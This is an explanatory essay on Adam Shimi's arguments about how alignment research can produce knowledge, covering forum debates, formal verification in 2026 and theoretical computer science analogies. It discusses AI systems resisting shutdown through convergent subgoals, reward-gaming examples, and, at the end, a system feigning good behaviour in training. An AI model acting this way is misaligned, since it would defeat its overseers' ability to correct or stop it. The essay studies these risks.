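# Adam Shimi on the "weird epistemologies" of AI alignment: solving problems before they appear

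## What Shimi argued in 2021 and how readers replied

AI alignment research tries to make advanced AI systems pursue what people intend. Much of it concerns systems more capable than any that exist, which makes its methods hard to judge. Adam Shimi, an independent alignment researcher with a doctorate on the theory of distributed computing, addressed this difficulty in *On Solving Problems Before They Appear*. He posted it on 11 October 2021 to the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two linked forums where much of the field's discussion takes place, and to the Effective Altruism Forum. He later joined Conjecture, an AI safety company, where he continued the theme in *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (2022).

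Shimi's 2021 post opens by imagining someone who must cure a disease that has not yet appeared. That person cannot gather even indirect data on the disease, test a drug against it or run any other experiment, and might reasonably conclude that there is nothing to do. Shimi thought alignment looked even worse, because the technology that would cause the problem did not exist yet either. Researchers were working on it anyway. Some reasoned abstractly, some studied the closest existing analogue of human-level AI, and others experimented with likely precursors, usually large language models. Shimi took for granted that this work should start before the systems arrive, and asked how it could produce knowledge and how anyone could tell whether it was making progress.

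### Why the usual methods lose their guarantees

Shimi uses the term "epistemic strategy" for a way of producing knowledge. Examples include predicting an outcome and testing the prediction, and proving that a problem has no efficient solution. Most people trust the strategies of science and engineering above all others, so Shimi starts with them.

Shimi borrows his description of science from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's book *Theory and Reality*, in which scientists take theoretical ideas and look for ways to expose them to observation. In Shimi's shorter version, they "say something about the world, then check if the world agrees". The check can be very indirect. Chemists synthesize molecules that nature never made to test the limits of their models. Astronomers infer black holes from gravitational waves and from the light of matter falling into them, and historians of ancient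 Rome compare texts with excavations. In each case, something exists, or once existed, that could show the theory to be wrong.

According to Shimi, engineers mostly tinker at first. They try the best solution they can think of, see how it fails, correct it or look for another approach, and repeat. His examples are the search for a cure for cancer and the building of the internet. Tinkering also requires having the thing itself to work on, because engineers learn from its failures.

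In 2021, the advanced systems that concerned alignment researchers did not exist yet, so there were no failures of those systems to study. Shimi adds that a first failure might be too dangerous to allow a second attempt. Researchers could get real results about toy versions of the problem and about systems they thought analogous. But applying any observation in alignment to the advanced systems requires analogy or extrapolation, and Shimi wants researchers to examine that step. Suppose a team finds a training method that stops a current language model from lying on a certain test. The experiment supports a conclusion about that model. To extend the conclusion to a much more capable future system, the team needs a further premise, for example that lying in the future system would have the same cause, and the experiment doesn't test that premise.

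From this he draws three claims:

1. Strategies from science and engineering "don't dominate other strategies in alignment research". They have no automatic priority over, say, a philosophical argument or a theorem.
2. Because knowledge about alignment is so hard to ground, researchers should use every epistemic strategy they can "find and get away with".
3. Researchers should make all these strategies explicit and examine them, the ones they adapt from science and engineering as much as the theoretical and philosophical ones.

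In the second claim, Shimi points alignment researchers to philosophy, the pre-mortems of complex projects (exercises in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why) and other fields. In the worked examples that fill the middle of the post, Shimi uses theoretical computer science, the mathematical study of computation and its limits, to interpret three well-known alignment arguments.

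Shimi qualifies the first claim. He rejects the conclusion of an earlier draft, that science and engineering can do nothing for alignment, and wants researchers to take inspiration from both. He compares them to tools so good that people usually get the result they want without knowing how the tools work. In alignment, those tools lose their "basically works all the time" status, and the user has to think about why they work. He also doesn't consider alignment unique, because many sciences use odd strategies, as does most work on predicting or steering the future. He thinks alignment stands out because researchers cannot experiment directly on what they study and because a great deal depends on the answer.

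The three claims are not equally strong. The first follows fairly directly from the missing access. The second needs more support than the post gives it, since a field that admits every strategy also admits bad ones, and "get away with" is a weak test for excluding them. Excluding them therefore depends on the third claim, because if a researcher states how an argument is meant to produce knowledge, others can see where it might fail.

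### The confusions that follow from unstated strategies

Shimi thought the field's silence about its methods was already doing harm. In machine learning, for example, capable researchers and engineers assumed that work would be valuable for alignment because it was done in the style of science and engineering. They produced many well-meant papers that did not address the problem and might speed up AI capabilities instead. Shimi stressed that he was not dismissing machine-learning work. He thought the useful part tended to come from people who knew that applying a method in a new setting takes care.

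The quality of criticism also suffered. Outsiders found the essays on the Alignment Forum short on formalism and concrete detail, and concluded that "this is stupid and people should stop doing that". Some alignment researchers dismissed applied work solely because it used current technology, having decided in advance that nothing about today's systems could carry over. Both groups objected to a kind of method without addressing particular arguments. Researchers who relied on different strategies also struggled to give one another useful feedback and to judge whether a piece of work had advanced the field.

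Shimi reports from experience that when courses ignore the variety of methods in alignment, or reduce the field to a handful of them, students learn the vocabulary and some of the concepts but have trouble contributing or criticizing. Some come away convinced that there is only one proper way to do alignment.

All this is one participant's diagnosis. Shimi names no cases and gives no count, and newcomers could have trouble contributing for other reasons, such as the difficulty of the subject.

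### Is alignment really so unusual?

Adam Shai, a neuroscientist who later turned to interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside trained AI models), doubted that the contrast with ordinary science was so sharp. Shai commented under the post that experimental neuroscientists are often unsure which questions to ask and take ideas from wherever they can, including philosophy, simple models, thought experiments and results that merely look elegant. They have the advantage that brains already exist to be studied, but nobody is certain what to look at in them or under what conditions. Neuroscientists therefore argue loosely from small laboratory tasks to behaviour in the world, and they too ask one another whether they are learning anything about how the brain works.

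Shimi agreed with nearly all of this but still saw two differences: neither the problem nor the technology existed yet, and the work might be urgent. He now compared alignment to trying to cure a disease of the human brain with no human brain to examine, only the brains of very old species in our evolutionary lineage. This fits the situation in 2021 better than the opening example, in which the doctor has nothing to study, because alignment researchers had language models and other systems that might be distant relatives of the thing they feared. The comparison also turns a difference of kind into one of degree, which depends on how closely those systems are related to it. A later essay on the same forums, *There is no royal road to alignment* (2022), went further in Shai's direction and suggested that alignment's "weird epistemology" is probably less peculiar than it seems to people working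 in the field.

Shai also wondered whether pure mathematics would be a better model than theoretical computer science. Shimi disagreed. He replied that pure mathematicians study abstractions for their own sake and do not check them against the world, whereas theoretical computer scientists work almost as abstractly but are constrained by what computers can and cannot do. His example was P, the class theorists use for problems a computer can solve in reasonable time. A problem is in P if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in the input size n, such as n² or n³. Polynomials are mathematically convenient because their sums are also polynomials: if solving problem A amounts to solving B three times and C twice, and B and C are both in P, then so is A. The drawback is that P also allows a running time of n raised to the power 10^100, which is impractical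 on any real machine. Shimi says theorists accept this because the problems they have placed in P have algorithms that run in about n³ steps or better. This claim is too sweeping, since some known algorithms have higher exponents, but it illustrates the habit he admires of keeping a convenient definition only as long as it matches practice.

Another reader, who had worked on early cosmology as a doctoral student, proposed that field as the closest parallel. Cosmologists who study the universe before recombination, when it first became transparent to light, cannot experiment on it or observe it directly, so they extrapolate known physics far beyond the range where there is reason to trust it. The reader had no method to pass on. The cosmologists they knew relied on personal intuition and disagreed sharply about how to apply probability to whole histories of the universe. The reader saw hardly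 any attempt to settle the matter, though such attempts may have gone on elsewhere. If that picture is fair, it lends some support to Shimi's third claim, that a field can go without direct access for a long time and still not examine its own methods. The parallel is imperfect because cosmologists can check their theories against traces the early universe left, and alignment researchers have no such traces of systems that nobody has built.

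### Holtman's defence of design by proof

The longest exchange began when Koen Holtman, an independent researcher with a background in industry, objected to Shimi's account of engineering. He pointed out that modern engineers use applied mathematics and materials science to design a bridge and validate the design before construction, rather than tinkering. Because engineers choose what to build, they can avoid the kinds of complexity that make evolved things, such as brains, hard to analyse. Holtman thought that people on the forum discussed AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual work) as though it were an evolved creature to observe. He wrote that this might help to show that a problem exists but would not do much to solve it.

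Shimi conceded the point about bridges but argued that it supported his case. Engineers need the science before they can design by calculation, and people built bridges for thousands of years without it. If alignment has no such science, designing by calculation is even further out of reach than tinkering. This answers the objection, but it also shows that the post's account of engineering was incomplete. Engineers do sometimes get a new kind of structure right the first time, by using a theory they have tested on other things, and alignment would need a theory like that.

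Holtman believed that part of one was already available in formal methods, the branch of computer science in which people prove mathematically that a design meets a written specification. Shimi knew the field well. He had studied engineering in Toulouse, a centre for formal methods, and done his doctorate in a formal methods laboratory. He admitted to strong opinions on the field's "complete irrelevance" to alignment.

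His first reason was speed. He said researchers had needed two years to verify CompCert, a compiler that does not even handle all of the C programming language. (A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions for the machine.) His second reason was that a proof needs a specification, and he thought writing one for alignment was about as hard as proving that P differs from NP, one of the hardest problems in computer science. Even if someone wrote a specification, he expected it to be far too complex for existing methods to check. He also worried about incentives. Companies pay for formal proof only where lives obviously depend on it, as in aircraft, and most AI developers did not believe that their products could cause a disaster. A careful laboratory that stopped for two years to prove things would lose the race to a careless one. He estimated that deep learning would produce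 the systems in question in 15 to 30 years, long before formal methods could.

Holtman proposed following the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's advice to develop program and proof together, so that each line of the proof suggests the next line of the program, rather than verifying millions of lines of finished code. He also wanted to specify particular safety properties one at a time, and thought it pointless to attempt all human goals and morality at once. He argued that researchers could spend their two years immediately, before anyone had AGI, and publish mechanisms that developers could later adopt much faster. When Shimi asked for examples, Holtman posted a long annotated list. It included several of his own papers on agents that accept correction and *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), in which Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong prove for some learning systems a property that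 bears on whether people can safely interrupt them. He acknowledged that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Corrigibility* (2015) helped to define such properties but reported failure to design an agent that provably has them.

Shimi held to his main point, replying that working hand in hand still requires a specification and that useful safety properties are extremely hard to specify for systems at that level. He added that the distributed algorithms where this approach had succeeded were shorter than a student's second or third programming project. Holtman countered that modern learning algorithms are also only a few lines of pseudocode. The training procedure is that short, but most of what a trained model does depends on billions of numbers learned in training, and a proof about the short program does not by itself constrain those numbers.

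### Formal proof in 2026

Five years later, the argument from speed no longer holds. AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks largely on their own, now write large numbers of formal proofs. A separate program checks every step, so readers don't have to trust the agent that wrote the proof.

The largest example comes from mathematics. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced the first complete computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Staff at Axiom Math directed dozens of agents for 24 days, and the agents wrote about 43.1 million lines in Lean, a language for machine-checkable proofs. Fifteen people had earlier spent six years on a computer-checked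 proof of just one component, the Feit–Thompson theorem, according to 韩 (2026) in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, a report in a Chinese science newspaper. The same report describes a team centred on Tsinghua University whose AI workflow covered that theorem and three more in about seven months. When the report came out on 3 September, the full classification still looked a very long way off, but Axiom announced its result on 26 October.

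Software is closer to Shimi's example, and verifying it has also become less laborious. *Pre-QED* (2026) notes that verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, once took roughly twenty person-years, and reports machine-checked proofs by agents across 123 software libraries. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes many agents working in parallel to verify xv6, a small operating system, with 1.6 million lines of proof development in Rocq, the current name of the proof assistant used for CompCert. These results make Shimi's expectation that an alignment specification would be too complex to check look much weaker, along with at least the part of his worry about incentives that rested on a two-year delay.

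His other objection has held up. Axiom's agents started from a statement that group theorists had agreed on for decades: every finite simple group belongs to one of a few known infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. They also started from a plan that the staff gave them, the initial blueprint published in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues. The agents did more than transcribe, since the project found 34 noteworthy places where the published record needed repair, the most substantial connected with the Unbalanced Group Theorem. But they didn't have to work out what the classification should say. In alignment, the question of what to prove is still open, and proving theorems won't answer it.

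Programmers who use agents for verification have run into the same limit on a small scale. *Intent Formalization* (2026) distinguishes a specification, which describes what a program should do, from verification, which checks that the program does it. *SWE-Proof* (2026) measured how much each matters by having agents fix real software faults. Writing their own specification and proving their fix against it did not improve the agents' results. When the experimenters supplied a correct specification, the share of faults resolved rose from 85.0% to between 94.0% and 96.2%, depending on the proof system. Less than half of that gain came from the specification revealing where in the code to look. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) found that agents could often turn an informal programming problem into a faithful specification, but were unreliable even on problems they could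 solve in code. A language model acting as judge missed 26% of the faulty specifications that a stricter evaluation caught.

These are specifications for ordinary programs, where someone who knows the right answer can be asked. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a project in which agents built a large collection of verified security software. One encryption component had a defect because its formal specification did not match the published standard, so a valid proof showed only that the code met the wrong specification. In this project, the errors that proof missed were caught by human review, compatibility with other software, and test vectors, which are published examples of correct input and output. All of these compare the specification with something that already exists. A specification of what people intend from a system far more capable than today's has no test vectors, so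 anyone who writes one faces the difficulty described in the 2021 post, that the formal statement might be wrong and the system that could show where does not exist yet.

Holtman's more modest programme holds up better here than the grand version that Shimi attacked. *Intent Formalization* recommends partial specifications where misunderstanding is most likely, much like Holtman's advice to go one property at a time. When proofs take little effort, this approach is worth trying for the conventional software around an AI system, such as the code that controls its permissions or shuts it down, because engineers can say fairly exactly what such code should do. The properties on Holtman's list are more ambitious, since they concern how an agent behaves when people try to correct it. Their proofs hold for idealized agents, and a proof checker cannot settle whether a trained network resembles one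 closely enough for the theorem to apply.

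## Three alignment arguments explained through theoretical computer science

Shimi matches each of the three alignment arguments in *On Solving Problems Before They Appear* with a technique from theoretical computer science that produces a similar kind of knowledge, though none of the matches is exact.

### Convergent subgoals and smoothed analysis

Some aims, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, help with many different final goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012, partly following the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them, a claim known as instrumental convergence. An AI system could resist being switched off simply because it cannot finish its task once it is off.

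Shimi reads Bostrom's claim about a wide range of goals as a claim about most possible goals. But nobody knows how future systems will get their goals, so it is unclear what we can learn from such a claim. Complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory a computation needs, had faced a similar problem with the inputs to algorithms.

Theoretical computer scientists usually judge an algorithm by its worst case, the largest number of steps it takes on any input of a given size. This measure works badly for the simplex algorithm, which George Dantzig introduced in 1947 for linear programming. Linear programming means finding the best value of a quantity, such as profit, under limits on things like labour and materials, where all the relationships are linear. The limits enclose a region with flat sides. The algorithm moves from corner to corner, improving the quantity until no neighbouring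 corner is better. In practice, the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem, but in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty published inputs on which it grows exponentially.

In a version with two variables, the task is to make y as large as possible, where x lies between 0 and 1, and y lies between x/4 and 1 − x/4. The region's four corners are (0, 0), (1, 1/4), (1, 3/4) and (0, 1). The best corner, (0, 1), is right next to the starting corner, (0, 0), but the algorithm can also reach it through the other two corners, because y rises at every step, from 0 to 1/4 to 3/4 to 1. With n variables the region has 2^n corners, and some versions of the algorithm visit them all. For n = 30 that is more than a billion corners.

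Averaging over random inputs gives a much better result for the simplex algorithm, but real linear programs don't look random. Spielman and Teng (2008), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, work first presented in 2001, therefore proposed a measure between the two. If T(x) is the running time on input x, the three measures are:

- worst case: the maximum of T(x) over all inputs x of a given size;
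- average case: the mean of T(x) over inputs drawn from some distribution;
- smoothed: the maximum over x of the mean of T(x + σg), where g is random Gaussian noise and σ sets its size relative to the input.

The smoothed measure becomes the worst case as σ shrinks to zero, and an average case when the noise is large enough to drown out the input. Spielman and Teng proved that a version of the simplex algorithm has a smoothed running time polynomial in the size of the problem and in 1/σ, so a user has to be unlucky to pick an input on which it is slow. They explain the name in a second article, also called *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*. If one plots running time against input and blurs the plot with a little noise, the smoothed running time is the highest peak that remains.

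According to Bach and Huiberts (2025), in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, the original polynomial bound grew as d^55 × n^86 × σ^−30 for d variables and n constraints. They reduced it to d^(11/4) × σ^(−1/2), times a power of log n, and proved that no simplex method can have a substantially better dependence on σ.

Shimi pictures a mostly flat landscape with a few very steep peaks. For the simplex algorithm, the peaks are the slow inputs, and a small change is enough to move an input off them. For alignment, he proposes that the peaks are the goals without convergent subgoals. He points out that users of the simplex algorithm want to avoid the peaks, while the designer of an AI system wants to land on one.

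#### Counting goals

He had in mind the mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019). They model the world as a Markov decision process, a set of states that an agent moves between by choosing actions. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving each state a number. An optimal policy is a way of acting that collects the most reward. To count goals, they take any reward function and rearrange its numbers among the states in every possible way. Roughly, they prove that if the options one action leads to include a copy of the options another leads to, the first action is optimal for at least as many of these rearranged goals as the second.

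Suppose that an agent has to choose between two exits. The left exit leads to outcome A. The right exit leads to a room from which the agent can go on to either B or C. Only the final outcome counts, and the rewards are 1, 2 and 3. There are six ways to assign them:

| Reward at A | Reward at B | Reward at C | Best exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | right |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | right |
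| 2 | 3 | 1 | right |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | left |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | left |

The right exit is best in four of the six rows. The general proof takes any row where left is best and swaps the rewards of A and B, which gives a row where right is best. Two different rows never turn into the same row, so there are at least as many rows for right as for left. Swapping A with C gives two more rows for right, so the majority here is two to one. The follow-up paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), uses such additional swaps to strengthen the result. In a small environment with a shutdown state and three other places where the agent can stay, the guaranteed share of goals that favour avoiding shutdown rises from one half to three quarters.

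If A is shutdown, the table is an argument that most goals favour staying switched on. It establishes a fact about the space of goals. Shimi adds that neither Bostrom nor Turner claims that every goal has convergent subgoals, or that people pick goals from this space at random. Both show that goals without convergent subgoals are heavily outnumbered, and take this as a strong sign that such goals are hard to hit.

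#### How the counting argument can fail

The analogy suggested some lines of attack to Shimi. Perhaps the way people choose goals for AI aims at the peaks, or perhaps people choose from a smaller space in which the peaks are broader, so that only small rearrangements of a goal matter. In the table, if designers only consider goals that put the top reward on A, only the last two rows remain, and left is best in both. The theorem is still true, but the majority no longer exists among the goals being considered, because exchanging A and B now produces a goal that no designer would choose.

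Turner later analysed the same restriction. Real reward functions depend on a few observable features, such as the dots eaten in Pac-Man, so most rearrangements of them are goals nobody would write down. The guarantee still holds for plausible goals if the swaps in the proof always turn one plausible goal into another. Turner and colleagues had already acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they thought it might still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

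Shimi's comparison is weakest where it treats rearrangements as small changes. Smoothed analysis changes every number in the input slightly, whereas swapping the best outcome with the worst changes a goal completely. Spielman and Teng distinguish their method from an earlier model by Haimovich and Adler, which picks the direction of each inequality at random, because different choices give radically different linear programs. Turner's count is closer to that earlier model. It shows that goals favouring shutdown are rare in the whole collection, but not that a designer who aims at one will narrowly miss it.

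Even for the simplex algorithm, whether a peak is fragile depends on the kind of noise. Bach, Black and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* that in most practical linear programs less than 0.1% of the entries are non-zero, while Gaussian noise makes all of them non-zero. If the noise affects only the entries that were already non-zero, the Klee–Minty inputs stay exponentially slow under one well-known rule for choosing the next corner. Bach and colleagues recommend observing how people write and use the algorithm before choosing the assumptions for a proof. The equivalent for AI would be to study how training produces goals before deciding which rearrangements to count.

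The philosopher Thorstad (2026) shows in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the count also depends on how the modeller divides up the world. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. The same thing happens in the table if someone splits A into three nearly identical outcomes. Three of the five outcomes are then on the left, so left is best for three fifths of the assignments, although nothing about the situation has changed. A defender could reply that a sensible agent would value the three versions of A about equally. That is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up the assumption that every rearrangement counts the same.

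Thorstad also doubts that rearranged goals reveal much about a system that has learned its values. If a person would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, that preference isn't just luck, and adding more possible crimes to the list doesn't make the person more likely to commit one. Thorstad concedes that training is imperfect, but thinks it would have to go badly wrong before the number of harmful options mattered.

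Turner has since rejected applying the theorems to trained systems in this way. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argues that reward during training strengthens the computations that led to it, and that the resulting system need not pursue reward at all. The optimal policy for a reward function may then be a poor guide to what training produces. Turner now says that he misdirected thousands of hours to proving power-seeking theorems, and lists both papers among irrelevant counting arguments. As evidence against such arguments, he cites a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples. Almost all the functions that fit those examples get other sums wrong, yet the trained network generalized. He still thinks the theorems reveal something about agents that choose plans by consulting an internal measure of value, and he worries about people who deliberately build agents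 and give them large-scale projects.

The informal argument for convergent subgoals is therefore stronger than the counting argument. A system that plans towards a long-term goal has a reason to stay switched on, though something else it values may outweigh that reason. The theorems can't establish how often training will produce such a system.

### Goodhart's law and reductions

According to Goodhart's law, a measure that tracks what people want tends to stop tracking it once someone optimizes the measure hard. In Shimi's example, you put on your running shoes only when you go for a run, so putting them on is a good proxy for running. If you maximize the proxy, you spend your time putting your shoes on and taking them off. AI researchers have seen the same thing in experiments. Thorstad describes an agent that earned reward for leaving few visibly unwatered tomatoes and learned to put a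 bucket over its head. Another system was supposed to stack a red brick on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red brick's top, so it stood the red brick on end.

A small formula shows why optimization strength matters. Suppose the proxy is x and the true value is x − x²/10. Both rise while x is below 5, so anyone who has seen only that range will think the proxy is excellent. The true value then falls, reaching zero at x = 10 and −20 at x = 20. A weak system that can only push x to 4 does well, while a much stronger one with the same instructions does serious damage. Alignment researchers use this pattern to argue that small errors in specifying what people want can have very large consequences.

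One objection is that the law assumes a fixed true objective. People's wishes change, and Shimi says his own differ from those he had ten years earlier. Without a fixed objective, it's unclear what the proxy stands in for.

Shimi answers with a reduction, the standard way for computer scientists to compare the difficulty of problems. Problem A reduces to problem B if a solution to B would give a solution to A. B is then at least as hard as A, so if A is impossible, B is too. For example, someone who can't run 5 km can't run a marathon either. Researchers who want an impossibility result therefore try to prove it for the easiest version of a problem. A famous example comes from distributed computing, Shimi's field. In 1985 Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that no deterministic procedure can guarantee that a group of computers will agree if messages can take arbitrarily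 long to arrive and even one computer may crash. A procedure that tolerated up to five crashes would also tolerate one, so such a procedure is impossible too.

In the argument about Goodhart's law, fixed values are the easy case and changing values are the hard one. If optimizing a proxy for fixed values already goes wrong, the argument goes, then optimizing one for changing values will too, so there is no need to settle whether people have "true values" that stay the same. Shimi says it's debatable whether changing values are the harder case, but he wants to shift the discussion to that question because the argument depends on it.

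Aligning an AI with changing values can be easier than aligning it with fixed ones. A fixed target is a special case of a moving one, so a method that copes with every possible movement also copes with none. But alignment only needs a method for the ways in which human values do change, and some kinds of change make the task easier. In the formula above, suppose that people gradually come to like the proxy for its own sake, so that the true value drifts from x − x²/10 to x. Pushing x up was a mistake at first, but by the end it is what they want. A method could succeed with this moving target and fail with the fixed one, so the reduction doesn't show that the moving targets people face are at least as hard as fixed ones. As with worst-case and typical inputs, the general problem can be hard even if the instances people face are not.

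That easy case is less reassuring if the AI system caused the drift, for example by persuading people to like what it already produces. Most people would want some say in how their values change. If the target includes that wish, a system that moves the target towards the proxy still misses the target. The harder problem that Shimi's argument needs may therefore be real, but showing this requires an argument about which changes in values are acceptable, and the comparison with running doesn't include one.

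The analogy is also looser than a computer scientist's reduction in two other ways. First, a reduction has to hold both problems to a comparable standard. Running 5 km in 15 minutes is harder for many people than finishing a marathon in six hours, and staying roughly in line with changing values could likewise be easier than matching fixed values exactly. Second, Goodhart's law is a generalization from cases, and no theorem shows that every proxy must fail. Even a perfect reduction would show only that the changing-values problem is at least as hard as the fixed-values one.

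### The orthogonality thesis and the barriers to P versus NP

Many newcomers to alignment suggest that a sufficiently intelligent system would work out what people really meant and correct itself. Bostrom's reply is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that competence and goals are largely independent, so a very capable system could have almost any goal. A system built to make as many paperclips as possible might understand that its makers never wanted it to seize resources to do so, but it would still go on making paperclips if that is its goal.

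Shimi regards the thesis as a result about reasoning more than about the world. It rules out arguments that derive good goals from competence alone. He compares it to the barriers that complexity theorists have found around the question of whether P equals NP, which are proofs that certain techniques cannot settle the question by themselves. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and P contains those it can also solve in polynomial time. Checking a completed sudoku is quick, but solving a very large one seems much harder. Most theorists expected P and NP to be different, but when Shimi wrote in 2021, decades of attempts had not produced a proof.

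Shimi doesn't name the barriers. There are three:

- **Relativization.** An oracle is an imaginary device that answers a certain kind of question in a single step. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay constructed one oracle that makes P and NP equal for computers that can consult it, and another that makes them different. An argument that works equally well with any oracle therefore can't settle the question in either direction. This rules out many of the classic techniques, including diagonalization used on its own.
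- **Natural proofs.** One way to show that P and NP differ is to find a property that most functions have, that no easily computed function has, and that a computer can test for efficiently, and then to show that some NP problem has it. In the 1990s Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich proved that no such property exists if there are sufficiently strong pseudorandom functions, which are easy to compute but which no efficient test can tell from random ones. The property would itself be such a test.
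- **Algebrization.** Around 1990 theorists got past relativization on other problems by turning logical formulas into polynomials. In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed that this method, even combined with the older ones, is not enough for P versus NP.

A theorist with a new proof idea can check whether it avoids all three. Shimi thinks the orthogonality thesis offers a similar quick check: if someone argues that AI will be aligned by default and appeals only to its competence, the argument must be missing something. He adds that exceptions to the literal statement undermine this check only if they make it possible to infer good values from competence. Bostrom himself allows some exceptions, such as goals that a system needs a minimum of competence to hold.

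The relativization barrier also shows how one could defend the orthogonality thesis rigorously. Baker, Gill and Solovay constructed two settings in which the same techniques work but the answers differ. The equivalent here would be two equally competent systems with different goals. Such a pair is easy to construct for an idealized planner, because a program that searches for the plan with the highest score will search just as well if someone reverses the sign of the score. It is less clear for trained systems, because the same training shapes both abilities and goals, and some combinations might hardly ever arise.

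The main difference between the two cases is that the barriers are theorems with exact definitions, while the orthogonality thesis is a philosophical argument. Experts can therefore usually tell whether a barrier applies to a technique, but people can disagree about whether a given case for alignment by default relies on competence alone. The natural proofs barrier does depend on an unproven assumption about pseudorandom functions.

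Thorstad told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad concludes that language models are much less likely than simple agents to exploit a badly specified goal, because they have absorbed so much about morality and human instructions. According to the thesis, the refusal alone can't support this conclusion, since a good answer to a moral question shows understanding but leaves open what the system would do. But Thorstad also relies on the way these models learn, from vast amounts of human writing and in an increasingly broad range of situations. If this training tends to instil human concerns along with knowledge of them, the thesis is no objection. Finding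 out whether it does requires evidence about how the models act when a bad shortcut is open to them.

Under the thesis, competence doesn't determine a system's goals, so we also can't conclude from competence alone that a system will be hostile or indifferent to people. Predicting either alignment or misalignment requires a further premise about how AI systems acquire their goals.

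## Six assumptions of ordinary research, and how they stand in 2026

In June 2022, Shimi turned his 2021 argument about the methods of science and engineering into a checklist. *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* lists six assumptions that researchers in most fields can make without noticing, and gives a reason to doubt each one in alignment. He later used the list to teach newcomers at Refine, Conjecture's incubator for alignment researchers.

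The title comes from the French philosopher of science Gaston Bachelard, who used "epistemological vigilance" for the habit of stating and questioning the assumptions behind one's theories and experiments. The sociologists Pierre Bourdieu, Jean-Claude Chamboredon and Jean-Claude Passeron adopted the phrase in *Le métier de sociologue* (1968), because standard methods can easily mislead sociologists. For example, if a researcher asks children to sort their games into three categories the researcher made up, the result does not confirm that the categories are real. A random survey loses the fine structure of who knows whom, so it only suits questions where that structure doesn't matter.

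### The six assumptions

Boundedness means that the quantities in a problem have limits that researchers can estimate. Bridge designers know roughly how much weight to expect, and cryptographers usually assume that an attacker can only carry out polynomial-time computations. Shimi could find no limit on how much a future AI system might work out or change, apart from the laws of physics, which are too loose to help. Distributed computing theorists often set no limit on message delays, and alignment researchers could likewise look for a solution that works without limits. They could also find a real limit low enough to be useful, or impose one. Shimi objects to people who assume a limit because their proof needs it and then convince themselves that it will hold.

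One reader doubted that superintelligence could do much that people cannot, given how far engineers have already optimized the world. Another replied that speed would be enough, because an AI system that learned in a year or two what would take people a century to discover could act on it before anyone had built defences. This reply assumes a very large lead rather than unlimited ability, and researchers could at least try to estimate that lead.

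The second assumption is that researchers have direct access to what they study. The 2021 post started from the lack of such access in alignment. Shimi now compares alignment to geology, archaeology and evolutionary biology, which study events that nobody can witness or recreate. Some people cite the lack of access as a reason to wait until advanced systems exist, but Shimi thinks they overlook the next assumption.

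Iteration means that people can safely learn by tinkering. Shimi's example is the Apollo programme, where engines blew up and metal sheets warped in tests, and engineers kept correcting the parts until they stopped breaking. AI developers may not be able to do this with a system that optimizes strongly, meaning that it steers the world towards outcomes that would otherwise be very improbable. If nobody can interrupt the system, the first serious failure could leave no chance to try again. Developers would have to solve the problem before running the system, or find a guarantee that running it is safe, which Shimi considers almost the same task. He sees similar conditions in preventing nuclear war and biological catastrophes.

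The Apollo example also offers some hope, because engineers did much of their testing on the ground, in simulated space conditions, and had to extrapolate to the real flight. But as with bridges, they could rely on tested physics, and alignment has no counterpart to that yet.

The fourth assumption, relaxed ergodicity, is named after an idea in statistical mechanics, where physicists can often predict how a gas will behave by averaging over the states its molecules could be in. In Shimi's looser version, an average over what a system might do now gives a good estimate of what it will do later. Strong optimization makes this estimate unreliable because the system selects which plan to follow. Suppose that one plan in 1,000 has a certain harmful effect, and that this effect helps the system reach its goal. Anyone who averages over random plans will ignore it. But if the system compares 5,000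 independent plans and chooses one with the effect whenever it finds one, the effect occurs with probability 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99.3%. Shimi treats convergent subgoals as a prediction about this kind of shift. He compares it to financial bets in which one outlier can matter more than everything before it.

Closedness means that researchers can study a phenomenon separately from the rest of the world. Shimi compares alignment to computer security, where attackers can learn secrets from details that a formal model leaves out, such as how much power a processor consumes. An AI system that optimizes strongly could exploit whatever its designers left out. Shimi found that theoretical alignment researchers were more alert to this than applied ones, perhaps because people in machine learning usually assume a closed system.

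The last assumption, which Shimi calls "Newtonian", is that a system responds to an intervention in a straightforward way, as an object does to a push. Cancer cells often don't. If a drug blocks some of their signalling pathways, they may switch to others. An AI system might similarly respond to correction by behaving well in training while keeping the aim its developers wanted to remove.

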